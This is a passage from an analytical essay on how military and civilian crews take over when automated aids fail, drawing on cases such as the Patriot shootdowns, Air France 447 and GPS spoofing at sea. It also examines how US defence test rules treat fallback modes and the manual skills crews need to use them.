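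By November 2019, 21% of those tested had "no concerns", up from 16%, according to *Navy Not Doing Enough to Evaluate Training Changes After Deadly Collisions* (2019). An officer quoted there saw "vast improvements" among graduates of the new course. However, a rise this small is hard to distinguish from chance, and detecting it reliably would take more than 1,100 officers in each group.

Brown called the 2018 results a baseline, and few such baselines are public. But they measure how well officers handled a ship with its radar and other equipment working. The Navy would have to repeat the test with some equipment switched off or giving wrong readings to learn how well the same officers cope with such failures. It ran the fleet-wide test once more in 2020, then replaced it with ten checks spread over an officer's career.

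### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. It needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

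John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, gives the fullest account of the crews. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to handle each step. The Army came out of that war with great confidence in the automatic mode.

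The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew believed it and fired in what they took to be self-defence. They failed at the first step, which was to notice that the classification was wrong. They had very little time and had been taught to trust the system.

After that, commanders wanted targets checked again before anything fired, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could then choose a target but not shoot. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens, and the tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor flew towards the false target, switched on its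 own seeker and found the F/A-18.

By then the commanders knew that Patriot could be wrong and had decided to put a person between the computer and the launch, but their fallback mode gave them less control than they thought. The director either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. Sanchez had made a similar mistake. He distrusted his automation and switched to a simpler setting, which gave him less control than he thought because he did not know which safeguard he had given up.

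Hawley blames the way the Army prepared its crews. After 1991, the Army cut their training and used less experienced people. An Army board of inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. Crews practised the steps for operating the system but rarely practised questioning it, so they were poorly prepared to override it. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people may be unable to do this reliably.

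The board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. He was judging with less hindsight than most people, because he had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on automation in this way. But his is one insider's account, and it has no comparison group of better-trained crews facing the same false tracks.

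In a letter published as *Controlling Armed Robots*, Hawley called the software's inability to handle unusual situations the core issue, made worse by poor training. A British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found several other causes. The aircraft's identification transponder was probably not working, Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the battery lacked communications links that could have given it a better picture of nearby air traffic. A well-trained operator might have doubted the system's classification of the aircraft as a missile, but would have had little information to check it against.

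American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in 2003, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. That is an error rate of 18% among engagements, not among all decisions, because it leaves out every friendly aircraft that the crews saw and did not shoot at.

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred its crews from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added similar incidents to their training, but did not lengthen the training much. Hawley wrote that, as of 2017, crews in operational tests still made such errors when events departed from the script.

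### Air France 447

The crews of the *McCain* and the Patriot batteries struggled to take control from a machine, whereas the crew of Air France 447 received control without requesting it. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors at about 35,000 feet and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

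The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The crew had no trouble with the first three steps. An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, the crew did not have to decide whether to take over, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls within seconds. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The right response to unreliable airspeed readings was to hold a known combination of pitch and engine power. Valid speed readings returned after about a minute, but the pilots never recognised the stall.

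The pilots also had misleading information. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall, but that protection switched off when the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat as valid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had done something wrong.

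The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where an airliner responds differently than it does near the ground, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. Commentators often draw a broader conclusion, that the crash proves automation makes pilots forget how to fly. Like Campbell landing her A-10, the co-pilots had to do something they had not practised, but she had an hour to think about it. Pilots who later faced blocked sensors in a simulator also flew close to a stall, which suggests that the weakness was not limited to this crew.

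The BEA also examined 13 earlier incidents in which similar Airbuses lost their airspeed readings in cruise. All the crews kept control, mostly staying within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, although some did not recognise the problem or follow the procedure. These incidents show that pilots can cope with the failure that occurred on Air France 447.

### A container ship aground off Jeddah

Since 2025, many ships' crews have had to deal with failures of satellite navigation. The best-known case is the container ship MSC *Antonia*, which ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off the Saudi port of Jeddah, on 10 May 2025. At one point its AIS signals showed it about 80 km inland (Maritime Risk International, *Spoofing grounding*, 2025).

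Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reports the conclusion of Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company unconnected with the lighthouse tender of the same name. The company based its conclusion on tracking data, not an official inquiry. Schuler calls the cause jamming, but describes false signals that misled the crew about their position, which is spoofing. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* says MSC had not publicly confirmed the cause.

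The tracking data make interference very likely, but they do not explain the grounding. If the crew saw their ship plotted in the desert, they would have known the position was false, but a smaller error, perhaps just before or after the large jumps, could have deceived them. Or they may have known that GPS was useless and then made a mistake with the radar or the chart. These failures occur at different steps and call for different training. To tell them apart, investigators would need interviews with the officers and the ship's voyage recorder, which stores bridge conversations and radar images.

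### The *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn*

Two tankers, the *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn*, collided and caught fire in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025, while Israel and Iran were firing missiles at each other. The coast guard of the United Arab Emirates rescued the *Adalynn*'s 24 crew. Al Shouk (2025) reported that the country's energy ministry said early findings pointed to a "navigational misjudgment" by one of the vessels. The ministry did not say which vessel, and it did not link the collision to electronic interference, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025).

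*Front Eagle*'s owner, Frontline, also called it a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict, according to Lloyd's List. But the ship's AIS had suffered interference more than 24 hours before the collision. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* links the collision more closely to interference, noting that GPS signals in the area were under attack and that *Front Eagle* turned sharply right beforehand. AIS tracks show both ships altering course towards each other.

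These accounts do not necessarily conflict. An officer who misjudges another ship's course because of a false AIS position has still made a navigational misjudgment. But two ships can also collide for ordinary reasons in an area of interference. Investigators cannot tell from the AIS tracks alone which happened, because AIS normally takes its positions from satellite navigation. If those signals were false, the apparent turn may be partly false too. A ship's own radar measures another vessel's distance and bearing directly, so the most useful question for investigators is whether either crew was watching the radar.

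### What a cruise ship's officers did with their radar

An older inquiry shows much more clearly how officers with radar and a view of the sea can still miss a wrong position. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with about 1,500 people aboard, and soon afterward the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver began to estimate the position from course and speed, without allowing properly for wind and current, and the autopilot steered by that estimate. About 34 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

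The crew saw much what a spoofed crew would see, a plausible position that was drifting away from the true one, although no enemy was involved. They had several chances to notice the error. A second navigation system, which used radio stations on land, had the right position throughout. One officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected one and assumed it was the right buoy. Another told the captain he had seen the next buoy when he had not. Lookouts reported lights that should not have been there.

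The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, poor training, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The crew failed at the first step, though they were using some of the right instruments. They used the radar to confirm the GPS position instead of working out a position independently. Telling crews to check their radar will not help much if they use it only to confirm GPS.

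### Interference in the 2026 Iran war

The Belfer Center's figure of more than 1,000 ships disrupted in one day does not show how their crews responded to the interference. Many must have carried on safely by radar, landmarks or dead reckoning. Others may have been at anchor, or in open water where they could go hours without an exact position.

Reports from crews are slightly more informative, because a crew that reports interference has noticed it. UKMTO (2025), a British office that relays security warnings to merchant ships, received numerous reports of interference between 3 and 7 October 2025, well above the number from the week before. Interference also occurs outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes seven ships that radioed about it while approaching Long Beach late one night in January 2026. Like the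 civilian pilots' reports from jamming tests, these messages cannot show what share of crews was deceived.

### Reversion in Ukraine

Ukraine's forces have repeatedly lost automated aids since 2022 and have often kept fighting without them. Their artillery crews used Excalibur, an American shell that steers itself to a target by GPS. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that they had largely stopped using it because Russian jamming had made it so inaccurate. They kept firing ordinary shells, which gunners aim by calculation. The gunners then correct their aim after seeing where the first shells land, often through a drone's camera.

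The crews had advantages that other crews in this section lacked. A shell that misses is easy to notice, and nobody had to take over within seconds. Most importantly, Excalibur had always been scarce, so the crews were already firing mostly unguided shells every day. However, they needed more unguided shells to hit the same target, which exposed the gun for longer.

Ukrainian forces had more trouble when they lost Starlink, the satellite internet service that carries much of their battlefield communication. Reuters reported in 2025 that when coverage was lost during a Ukrainian advance in the south in 2022, drones could not send back video, long-range artillery units struggled to aim, and a planned encirclement failed. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, disputed the report.

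On 24 July 2025 a worldwide fault cut off Starlink for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that units had carried out missions without the usual video feeds and had used attack drones for reconnaissance. Units had therefore reverted to fallback methods in combat, but Brovdi gave no figures for cancelled missions or missed targets, and he took the outage as a warning about depending on one system. Units had also gained practice and other equipment in nearly three more years of war, so we cannot tell from a comparison with 2022 which of these helped.

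### Failures get reports and successes rarely do

The surviving record heavily overrepresents cases in which crews failed to recover. An accident produces an inquiry, a court case or at least an insurance claim, but a navigator who spots a false position, switches to radar and reaches port may leave only a line in the logbook.

In an invented example, crews lose an aid 1,000 times in a year and fail to cope ten times, a failure rate of 1%. Investigators write up nine of the ten failures, and somebody records 20 of the 990 successes. A reader of all the published cases would find nine failures among 29, or 31%. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not help, because they would be just as unrepresentative.

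Secrecy can distort the record in the other direction, because a force may publicise a pilot who lands a damaged aircraft but classify the report on a battery that fired at a friendly aircraft. Crews that never noticed a false reading and escaped harm by luck appear in neither kind of report.

To calculate a rate, researchers would have to count every crew that lost an aid, whatever happened next. Researchers at Georgia Tech have started on part of this work with a study of 367,000 ships that identified 22 hot spots for spoofing (RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026)). Insurers have a financial reason to help, and RNTF's *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026) reports that they are increasingly worried about interference. But their claims files also record only losses, so they leave out crews that lost an aid and came to no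 harm.

The US Navy may be closer to having the right data. Since 2018 its ship-driving officers have had to record every watch in a personal logbook, and the Navy has compared the entries of more than 1,400 officers with their scores on the new skill checks, according to GAO. Officers can already record the complexity of each watch in the logbook. If they also recorded each time they lost or doubted an aid, and what they did next, the Navy could begin to count the times crews took over successfully.

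## What test rules require of fallback modes

Commander Sanchez did not know which safeguard he gave up when he chose backup manual mode, and the officer directing the Patriot batteries did not foresee that a launcher brought to ready would fire. Realistic tests of these fallbacks could have exposed the problems before anyone died. Whether testers run such tests depends partly on the rules they follow. American rules specify exactly how some equipment must behave after a failure, but are much vaguer about how well its crew must cope.

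### Three levels of flying quality

The most exact requirement is in MIL-F-8785C, a specification the US military issued in 1980 for how its piloted aircraft should handle. MIL-STD-1797 replaced it in 1987 and kept the same basic scheme. The 1980 specification aimed to make an aircraft safe and good enough for its mission "regardless of design implementation", according to EverySpec's *MIL-F-8785C, Military Specification* (1980). Engineers could use cables, hydraulics or computers, as long as a pilot could fly the aircraft.

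The specification divides a flight into phases, such as take-off, approach and landing, and defines three levels of flying quality. At Level 1, flying qualities are "clearly adequate" for the phase, in the wording reproduced by GlobalSpec. At Level 2, the pilot can still complete the phase, but with more work or less success. At Level 3, the pilot can control the aircraft safely, but the workload is excessive or the aircraft is no longer good enough for the mission. A pilot at Level 3 might have to break off an attack but should still be able to land.

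An aircraft may drop to a worse level after a failure, but only rarely. The limits in the table apply at the speeds and altitudes the aircraft needs for its missions.

| Level | Flying qualities | Permitted chance of dropping to this level | Matching test-pilot ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearly adequate | Not applicable | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Adequate, with more work or less success | Less than one flight in 100 | 4 to 6 |
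| 3 | Safe to control, but too demanding or not good enough for the mission | Less than one flight in 10,000 | 7 to 9 |

To check a design, engineers list the failures that would put the aircraft at each level and add up their probabilities. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, each of which fails on one flight in 500 (an invented figure). Losing one puts the aircraft at Level 2, and losing both puts it at Level 3. The chance of losing one is about 2 × 0.002, or one flight in 250, which is within the Level 2 limit. If the systems fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.002 × 0.002, or one flight in 250,000, which is well within the Level 3 limit. But the design would exceed the Level 3 limit if a fire that destroyed both systems broke out on one flight in 5,000.

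The Air Force published a background guide by Moorhouse and Woodcock that explains the 1980 revisions and gives supporting data. The US Army's helicopter standard, *ADS 33E PRF*, also sets allowable levels by probability, with separate rules for specific failures. It distinguishes between the levels engineers predict from measurements and the levels pilots assign after flying the helicopter.

### How test pilots rate an aircraft

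Pilots usually assign a level with a ten-point scale that George Cooper and Robert Harper published in 1969. Before the flight, the testers choose a task and set desired and adequate standards for it. For a landing, the desired standard might be touching down within 200 feet of a mark, and the adequate standard within 500 feet.

The pilot then answers up to three questions. The first is whether the aircraft was controllable. If not, it gets a 10. The second is whether the pilot could reach the adequate standard with a tolerable workload. If not, the rating is between 7 and 9. The third is whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. If so, it gets a rating from 1 to 3, and if not, a 4, 5 or 6.

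The rating therefore depends on workload as well as accuracy. A pilot who lands on the mark but has no attention to spare for the radio should give a poor rating. This makes the scale useful for fallback modes, because a crew that has just lost one aid often has other problems.

However, the rating describes an aircraft flown by a test pilot, who is highly skilled and has prepared for the failure. Squadron pilots may do much worse. In Gray's simulator, qualified A-10 pilots crashed far less often in manual reversion once they had practised, although the aircraft's flying qualities had not changed. The required level of flying quality applies to the equipment, so a fallback mode can meet it even if the crew lacks the skill to use that mode.

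### A limit that includes the crew

A similar limit for navigation aids would have to account for the crew. In the invented four-condition field trial, 61% of crews reached the last checkpoint after their GPS went wrong without an alarm, so 39% failed. If that fault happened on one mission in 200, it would cause about one mission in 500 to fail. Limiting these failures to one mission in 10,000 would require the fault to happen on no more than about one mission in 3,900.

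If the crews' map reading gets worse through disuse, perhaps only 70% of those that take over in time will reach the checkpoint, instead of 85%. About half of all crews would then fail after a silent fault, so to meet the limit, the aid could go wrong on no more than about one mission in 5,000. An aid that met the limit when it entered service could therefore break it a few years later without any change in the equipment. Testers would discover this only by testing the crews again.

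This kind of calculation is much less useful when an enemy causes the failure. Engineers can estimate how often a hydraulic pump will wear out, but an enemy can choose when to switch on a jammer. Within the jammer's range, the chance of losing GPS may be close to 100%, and the result depends on the backup equipment and the crew. Testers have to stage the attack to find out how well they perform.

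### Attacking a system while its crew is working

The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), DoD Manual 5000.99, covers how well a system and its users survive an attack and recover from it. The Pentagon issued the manual on 9 December 2024 as part of a set of rules for operational tests.

The testers first work out which functions the mission depends on and how an enemy could attack them. They then use the system's weaknesses to "attempt to degrade critical mission functions while the users are conducting missions". The attack may be physical, electronic or through a computer network, and a team of military hackers acts as the enemy online. The testers watch how the users, maintenance staff and network defenders respond until the system is fully restored.

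The survivability manual requires testers to report much of the data that a study of manual reversion would need. They must record what prompted each response, who acted, whether the response worked and how long it took, and count both false alarms and real detections. They must also evaluate any backup systems, note whether the attack damaged those too, and report whether the unit recovered "full or decremented capability".

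Testers may simulate part of an attack with a "white card" when a live test would be too expensive or impractical. If an observer hands a navigator a card that reads "GPS lost", the navigator does not have to notice the failure or decide to stop trusting the receiver. Testers must report every white card they use, so a careful reader can tell which tests skipped those steps.

A larger weakness is that the manual concentrates on restoring the system. If a network attack shuts down a headquarters' planning software during a test and the defenders restore it in 40 minutes, the test shows that the defenders are quick but leaves open whether the staff could have written the plan by hand, because they may have just waited. In a three-week outage, the staff's ability to plan by hand would matter far more than the speed of the repair.

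The manual is also about attacks, but a force can lose an aid for other reasons. Nobody at a headquarters could have restored Claude after its withdrawal, for example. The manual's list of risks includes software or hardware from suppliers that the government has suspended or excluded from procurement. Checking for such components could warn a commander that an aid might disappear, but it would not show how the staff would work without it.

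### Testing the people who use an AI model

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), a companion to the survivability manual, adds rules for systems that use AI. Two of them concern abilities a crew needs to take over. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it "exits the expected performance envelope", meaning it is working outside the conditions it can handle. They must also evaluate whether users can "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" in time to prevent harm.

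These rules fit the Patriot shootdowns well. A tester could put a friendly aircraft on the screen, have the computer label it as a missile, and count how many crews hold their fire. To measure how well operators predict the system's behaviour, the tester could pause the exercise, ask them what the system will do next, and compare their answers with what it does. The AI manual does not prescribe either method or set a pass mark, so a programme could meet the rule with a thorough experiment or with something much weaker.

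The manual's requirements for testing the model itself are far more specific. Testers need an independent data set that shares no examples with the data developers used to build and check the model. They must keep it from the developers, and it must include conditions that are new to the model. The manual has no such rule for the crew, so a crew could pass a test on a failure it had rehearsed all week.

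The AI manual also provides for a kind of fallback. Test organisations must support the monitoring of a system in service, including the ability to "revert to prior versions or safer modes if problematic performance occurs". Reverting to an earlier version replaces one automated aid with another, which would help if an update had made the model worse, but not if the headquarters had lost its network. A safer mode might mean that people take over, or only that the software acts more cautiously.

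Under the manual, testers connect the live system to simulations when a failure is too rare or dangerous to stage with real equipment. They can then explore how the system fails and how it performs in a degraded mode. The same simulations could include a run with the AI switched off, at little extra cost.

As issued, the manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Pentagon planned to add them once test procedures had matured. The exclusion is not entirely consistent, since the manual requires test plans to allow for "hallucinations". The exclusion probably reflected an honest judgement of how well anyone could test such models in 2024. But staffs have since begun using language models for intelligence and planning, so the manual leaves out some of the tools that most urgently need a fallback.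 The general rules on operational testing and survivability do not exclude these models.

### Three tests that the rules do not require

Two more documents from the same day bear on fallback modes. The main one, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or DoD Instruction 5000.98, sets the overall policy. The department's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), or DoD Manual 5000.100, covers the plan that each programme must write.

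None of the four documents requires a trial with the AI removed, an unaided baseline, or a retest of manual skill after years of using an aid. The table gives the clause that comes closest to each.

| Test | Closest clause | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with the AI removed | Testers "attempt to degrade critical mission functions" (survivability manual) | They need not choose the AI, or keep it off long enough for people to do its work |
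| Unaided baseline | Planners give a "comparison to any related legacy systems" (planning manual) | They can compare features on paper without testing a crew |
| Retest of skill | The "passage of time" may trigger a new evaluation (main instruction) | Each programme chooses its own triggers and what to measure |

The main instruction also requires testers to evaluate what happens to a mission when systems can no longer exchange information properly. This would include the loss of an aid, such as when a headquarters loses its connection to Maven. Testers could comply by cutting the connection for a day and scoring the staff's work, but they could also comply by measuring how many messages arrive late.

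The lack of an unaided baseline makes it hard to interpret any result from a degraded mode. The main instruction defines recovery partly by a system's effectiveness afterwards "as compared to full operational capability", so testers compare it with the system working normally. Suppose a crew completes 90% of its tasks with an aid and 55% after losing it (invented figures). The testers would report a drop of 35 percentage points. If crews who always work by hand also complete 55%, the aid was very useful, and more practice may not help much. If they complete 75%, 20 of the 35 points are due to something else, such as lost skill or the difficulty of taking over halfway through a task.

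For software, the planning manual comes closer to requiring a baseline. Planners must list the older systems that will still be running when the new one is first released, and answer "will these systems be tested concurrently?" If the answer is yes, testers can give the same task to a crew with the new system and a crew with the old one. But planners may answer no, and nobody can run that comparison once the military has switched off the old system.

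The best time to measure a baseline is during the initial operational test, which a major programme must complete before full-rate production, because many of the participants will have done the job the old way until recently. Their skills will have had little time to fade, so their results without the aid are likely to be the best the force will get. A force that never repeated the trial could be falsely reassured for years.

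### Watching for drift in the model but not in the crew

The rules do provide for testing after a system enters service. Under the main instruction, the programme manager and the testers agree on what would trigger a new evaluation, such as a change of mission or the passage of time. They look for "drift or degradation" in the system's effectiveness, which the instruction defines as how well "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions. A unit includes its people, so a tester could reasonably argue that fading skill counts as degradation.

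In practice, a programme would have to think of this for itself. The other reasons for follow-up testing are a modified system, an observed drop in performance, a new environment, a new mission or a new threat. None of these applies to a crew that is losing its manual skills while its aid still works. The crew's performance with the aid may even be improving, and nobody will observe the drop in manual performance until the aid fails or somebody runs a test without it.

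The AI manual does not mention crews' manual skills either. It requires testers to help detect data drift, which happens when the data reaching a model in service no longer resembles the data it learned from. Programmes must also have a plan for spotting changes in the system's design or surroundings that might call for another test. These precautions are sensible because a model can get worse without anybody changing it, and a crew's manual skills can decline in the same way.

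The planning manual requires measures of the users' workload, awareness of the situation and trust in the system. Collecting these every year could give some warning. If trust kept rising while awareness fell, the crew would probably be relying more heavily on the aid. But the crew would still be using the aid when they were measured, so the results might not show how well they could work without it. Volz's students did very well with a tablet until the visit when they had to go back to the slide rule.

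One can reasonably object to requiring all three tests for every system. Some tasks have no manual fallback worth testing; no crew could intercept a ballistic missile by hand, for example. Operational tests are also expensive, and each run without the aid leaves less time to test the product the military is buying. Programme managers are responsible for that product, while a squadron's commanders and trainers are responsible for the squadron's skills five years later.

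The rules allow a cheaper approach. Under the main instruction, testers are to use data from training and exercises as much as they can. A unit already on exercise could do part of its work without the aid while testers recorded the results. Programmes that buy software under the Pentagon's fast-track rules must deliver new capabilities at least once a year, with testing to support the releases. Each of those tests could also include one run by hand.

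Published test results rarely include a score for a crew working in a degraded mode. The MAPS test only compared two aids. DOT&E came closer in its test of early handheld receivers, because it judged the squads' reconnaissance as well as the equipment, but those squads still had an aid designed to resist the attack.

### Navigation equipment that keeps working

The Pentagon has a separate, older rule for satellite navigation, Department of Defense Instruction 4650.08, *Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) and Navigation Warfare (NAVWAR)* (2018). Navigation warfare means protecting one's own use of position and time signals while denying them to an enemy. The instruction covers every military system that produces or uses position and time information.

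A system complies if it "continues to provide trusted PNT [positioning, navigation and timing] information" for as long and as accurately as the mission requires, in the conditions it is likely to meet. Each programme sets its own figures. For example, if an aircraft's mission lasts eight hours, its navigation must stay accurate for eight hours in the worst jamming that planners expect. The programme then chooses a mix of equipment to achieve this, such as an antenna that resists jamming and a second source of position data.

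This is more exact than anything in the AI manual, but it requires only that the aid survive, so a ship could comply fully even if nobody aboard had ever used a sextant. The approach makes sense up to a point, because a receiver that keeps working under jamming is better than a crew that copes well without one. It doesn't help once conditions are worse than the planners expected, which is when the crew would need their manual skills.

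The navigation instruction includes people in one place, where it requires the heads of the military departments to "conduct tests training and exercises" under navigation warfare conditions. It also requires planners to consider the danger of relying on a single source of position. These clauses give a commander good grounds for making crews practise with GPS jammed. They do not specify how often crews should practise or how well they should do, so a unit could comply by holding a single exercise, even if its crews navigated poorly.

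### Weapons that stop, and machines that back up machines

Fallbacks serve a different purpose in rules for autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, a system must finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. Stopping is a good fallback for a weapon that might hit the wrong target, but it would be a poor one for a ship's steering in a crowded strait.

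The directive also requires displays that make the system's status clear, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The *McCain*'s steering system was not a weapon, so the directive did not cover it, but the ship's crew needed both. The armed services must train operators to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, and must review that training periodically. This comes closer to maintaining human skill than most of the test rules do, but the skill is supervising the weapon rather than doing its job without it.

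Changes to an autonomous weapon's software call for new tests to confirm that its safety features still work. As with the AI manual, the trigger is a change in the machine, so no new test is triggered when a gunner forgets how to aim without the system.

In 2025 the Pentagon's research and engineering office added guidebooks on developmental testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. This testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, so it is a good time to check whether the system fails safely. One common technique is runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor tracks a complicated controller and switches to a more predictable one if the system nears a limit. The backup controller can take over in a fraction of a second and, unlike a human operator, doesn't lose skill without practice. But if the power fails, the monitor and both controllers may stop together, and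 a person then has to take over.

Britain's main rule on military AI is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted two years earlier. One is reliability, which includes regular checks that a system still performs within acceptable limits, especially if it learns over time or moves to a new setting. A very reliable system would pass these checks every year, but by Bainbridge's argument, its users would also have the least practice at working without it.

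### Who approves the test plan

Because the rules leave so much to judgement, a lot depends on who reviews each plan. Under the main instruction, operational testing of a programme overseen by DOT&E could not begin until the office had approved the plan. If the testers failed to collect any required data, the test was incomplete unless DOT&E waived the requirement. A major programme could not move to full-rate production until the office had sent its report to the defense secretary and Congress. A DOT&E official who wanted a trial without the AI could therefore press for one, even though no manual required it.

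For other programmes, the planning manual assigns approval to the official who decides whether the programme proceeds. That official may be just as careful, but has a schedule to keep and less reason to ask for a test that could make the programme look bad.

In May 2025, about five months after the new rules appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its government staff from 94 to 46 and to stop using support contractors. He argued in his memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the smaller office might not be able to oversee important programmes properly.

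The system has some duplication. Under the main instruction, each service has its own agency that plans and runs operational tests, and that agency and DOT&E then analyse the results independently. Supporters of the cut can fairly ask why the Pentagon pays for the same analysis twice, and why a programme should wait for a second office to approve its plan.

The case against the cut is that the two offices answer to different people. A service's test agency reports to the head of that service, who may badly want the new system. DOT&E reports to the defense secretary and Congress, and has no system of its own to deliver. A second analysis is wasteful only if the first is always sound. There is already little published about crews, and much of what outsiders know about these tests comes from DOT&E's reports.

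The cut could affect fallback modes in particular, because Hegseth also told the office to drop work that the law does not require. The law requires realistic operational testing of major systems, but neither it nor the Pentagon's manuals explicitly require a trial without the aid. A smaller staff has less time to argue for optional tests. But the larger office had not made such trials routine before 2025, so more staff would not be enough without a clearer rule.

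In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to the joint system for setting military requirements, which the planning manual uses as a source for test plans. The main instruction also refers testers of AI systems to a manual numbered 5000.97, but the Pentagon issued the AI manual as 5000.101. Any revision could add a trial without the aid, using a single sentence that requires testers to measure how well typical crews do the task with the aid switched off or explain why the task has no manual fallback.

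## Which unaided skills to keep, and how

If a trial with the aid switched off shows that a crew does badly without it, the force has to decide whether the missing skill is worth the training time, which could otherwise be spent learning to fight with the aid. The US Army is trying to teach both kinds of skill. *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Army officials wanted soldiers to learn the basics of drones and other unmanned systems. Two months later, *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026) reported that the Army was also putting new emphasis on its most elementary skills, because soldiers may not have GPS or radio in a future war.

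### A competence line

Reid proposes that the Army draw a "competence line" that sorts tasks into three groups. Machines would do the first group, people and machines would share the second, and soldiers would have to be able to do the third alone. Commanders would decide which tasks go in each group, then train and test their soldiers accordingly. In a headquarters, for example, software might sort incoming reports, a planner and a language model might draft the order together, and the planner might still need to be able to write a short order unaided.

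Reid wants soldiers to understand the tasks, assumptions and decisions that AI handles for them, so that they can check the aid as well as replace it. A logistics officer who has never worked out how much fuel a brigade burns is unlikely to notice when the software's figure is half what it should be. If Reid is right, unaided skills are useful even when the aid hasn't broken down. Shen and Tamkin's results on finding errors in code partly support this view.

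Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, apply similar reasoning to senior commanders. They argue that a commander's judgement grows through repeated practice at deciding with incomplete information, so officers who always start from an AI recommendation may never develop it. They want military academies to teach officers to challenge AI recommendations, and headquarters to keep an "analogue fallback". They argue largely from Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist of war, and ran no experiment of their own. But if judgement does take a career to form, a week's refresher course could not restore it.

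Manual practice seems to sacrifice more performance when the aid is much better than the people. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which planning software produced plans rated 97% viable in less than a minute. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and their plans were rated 48% viable. The software's vendor had cleaned the data beforehand and the trial lasted only two weeks, so the advantage in a real headquarters is probably smaller.

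Richards and Arrington propose using AI to make staffs smaller, and so easier to move and hide. They also warn that spare people help a headquarters survive a cut network link or the loss of a section chief. A smaller staff limits what training can do, because 10 planners who are excellent at working by hand may still be too few to do the work that 40 used to do that way.

### Buying a second aid instead

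A force could instead spend the money to make the loss less likely. For navigation, it could buy receivers for M-code, an encrypted military GPS signal that is harder to jam, or antennas that suppress a jammer's signal. It could also add inertial sensors, which an enemy cannot jam.

Even the companies that sell this equipment described its limits when White interviewed them. Enough jammers, or one powerful enough, can defeat the antenna. Accurate inertial units are too heavy for many drones. Smoke can interfere with systems that navigate by camera. Satellites in lower orbits still send radio signals, which an enemy can jam.

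Inertial sensors also drift. If a sensor's measurement of acceleration is wrong by a constant amount *a*, the error in position after a time *t* is roughly:

position error = ½ × *a* × *t*²

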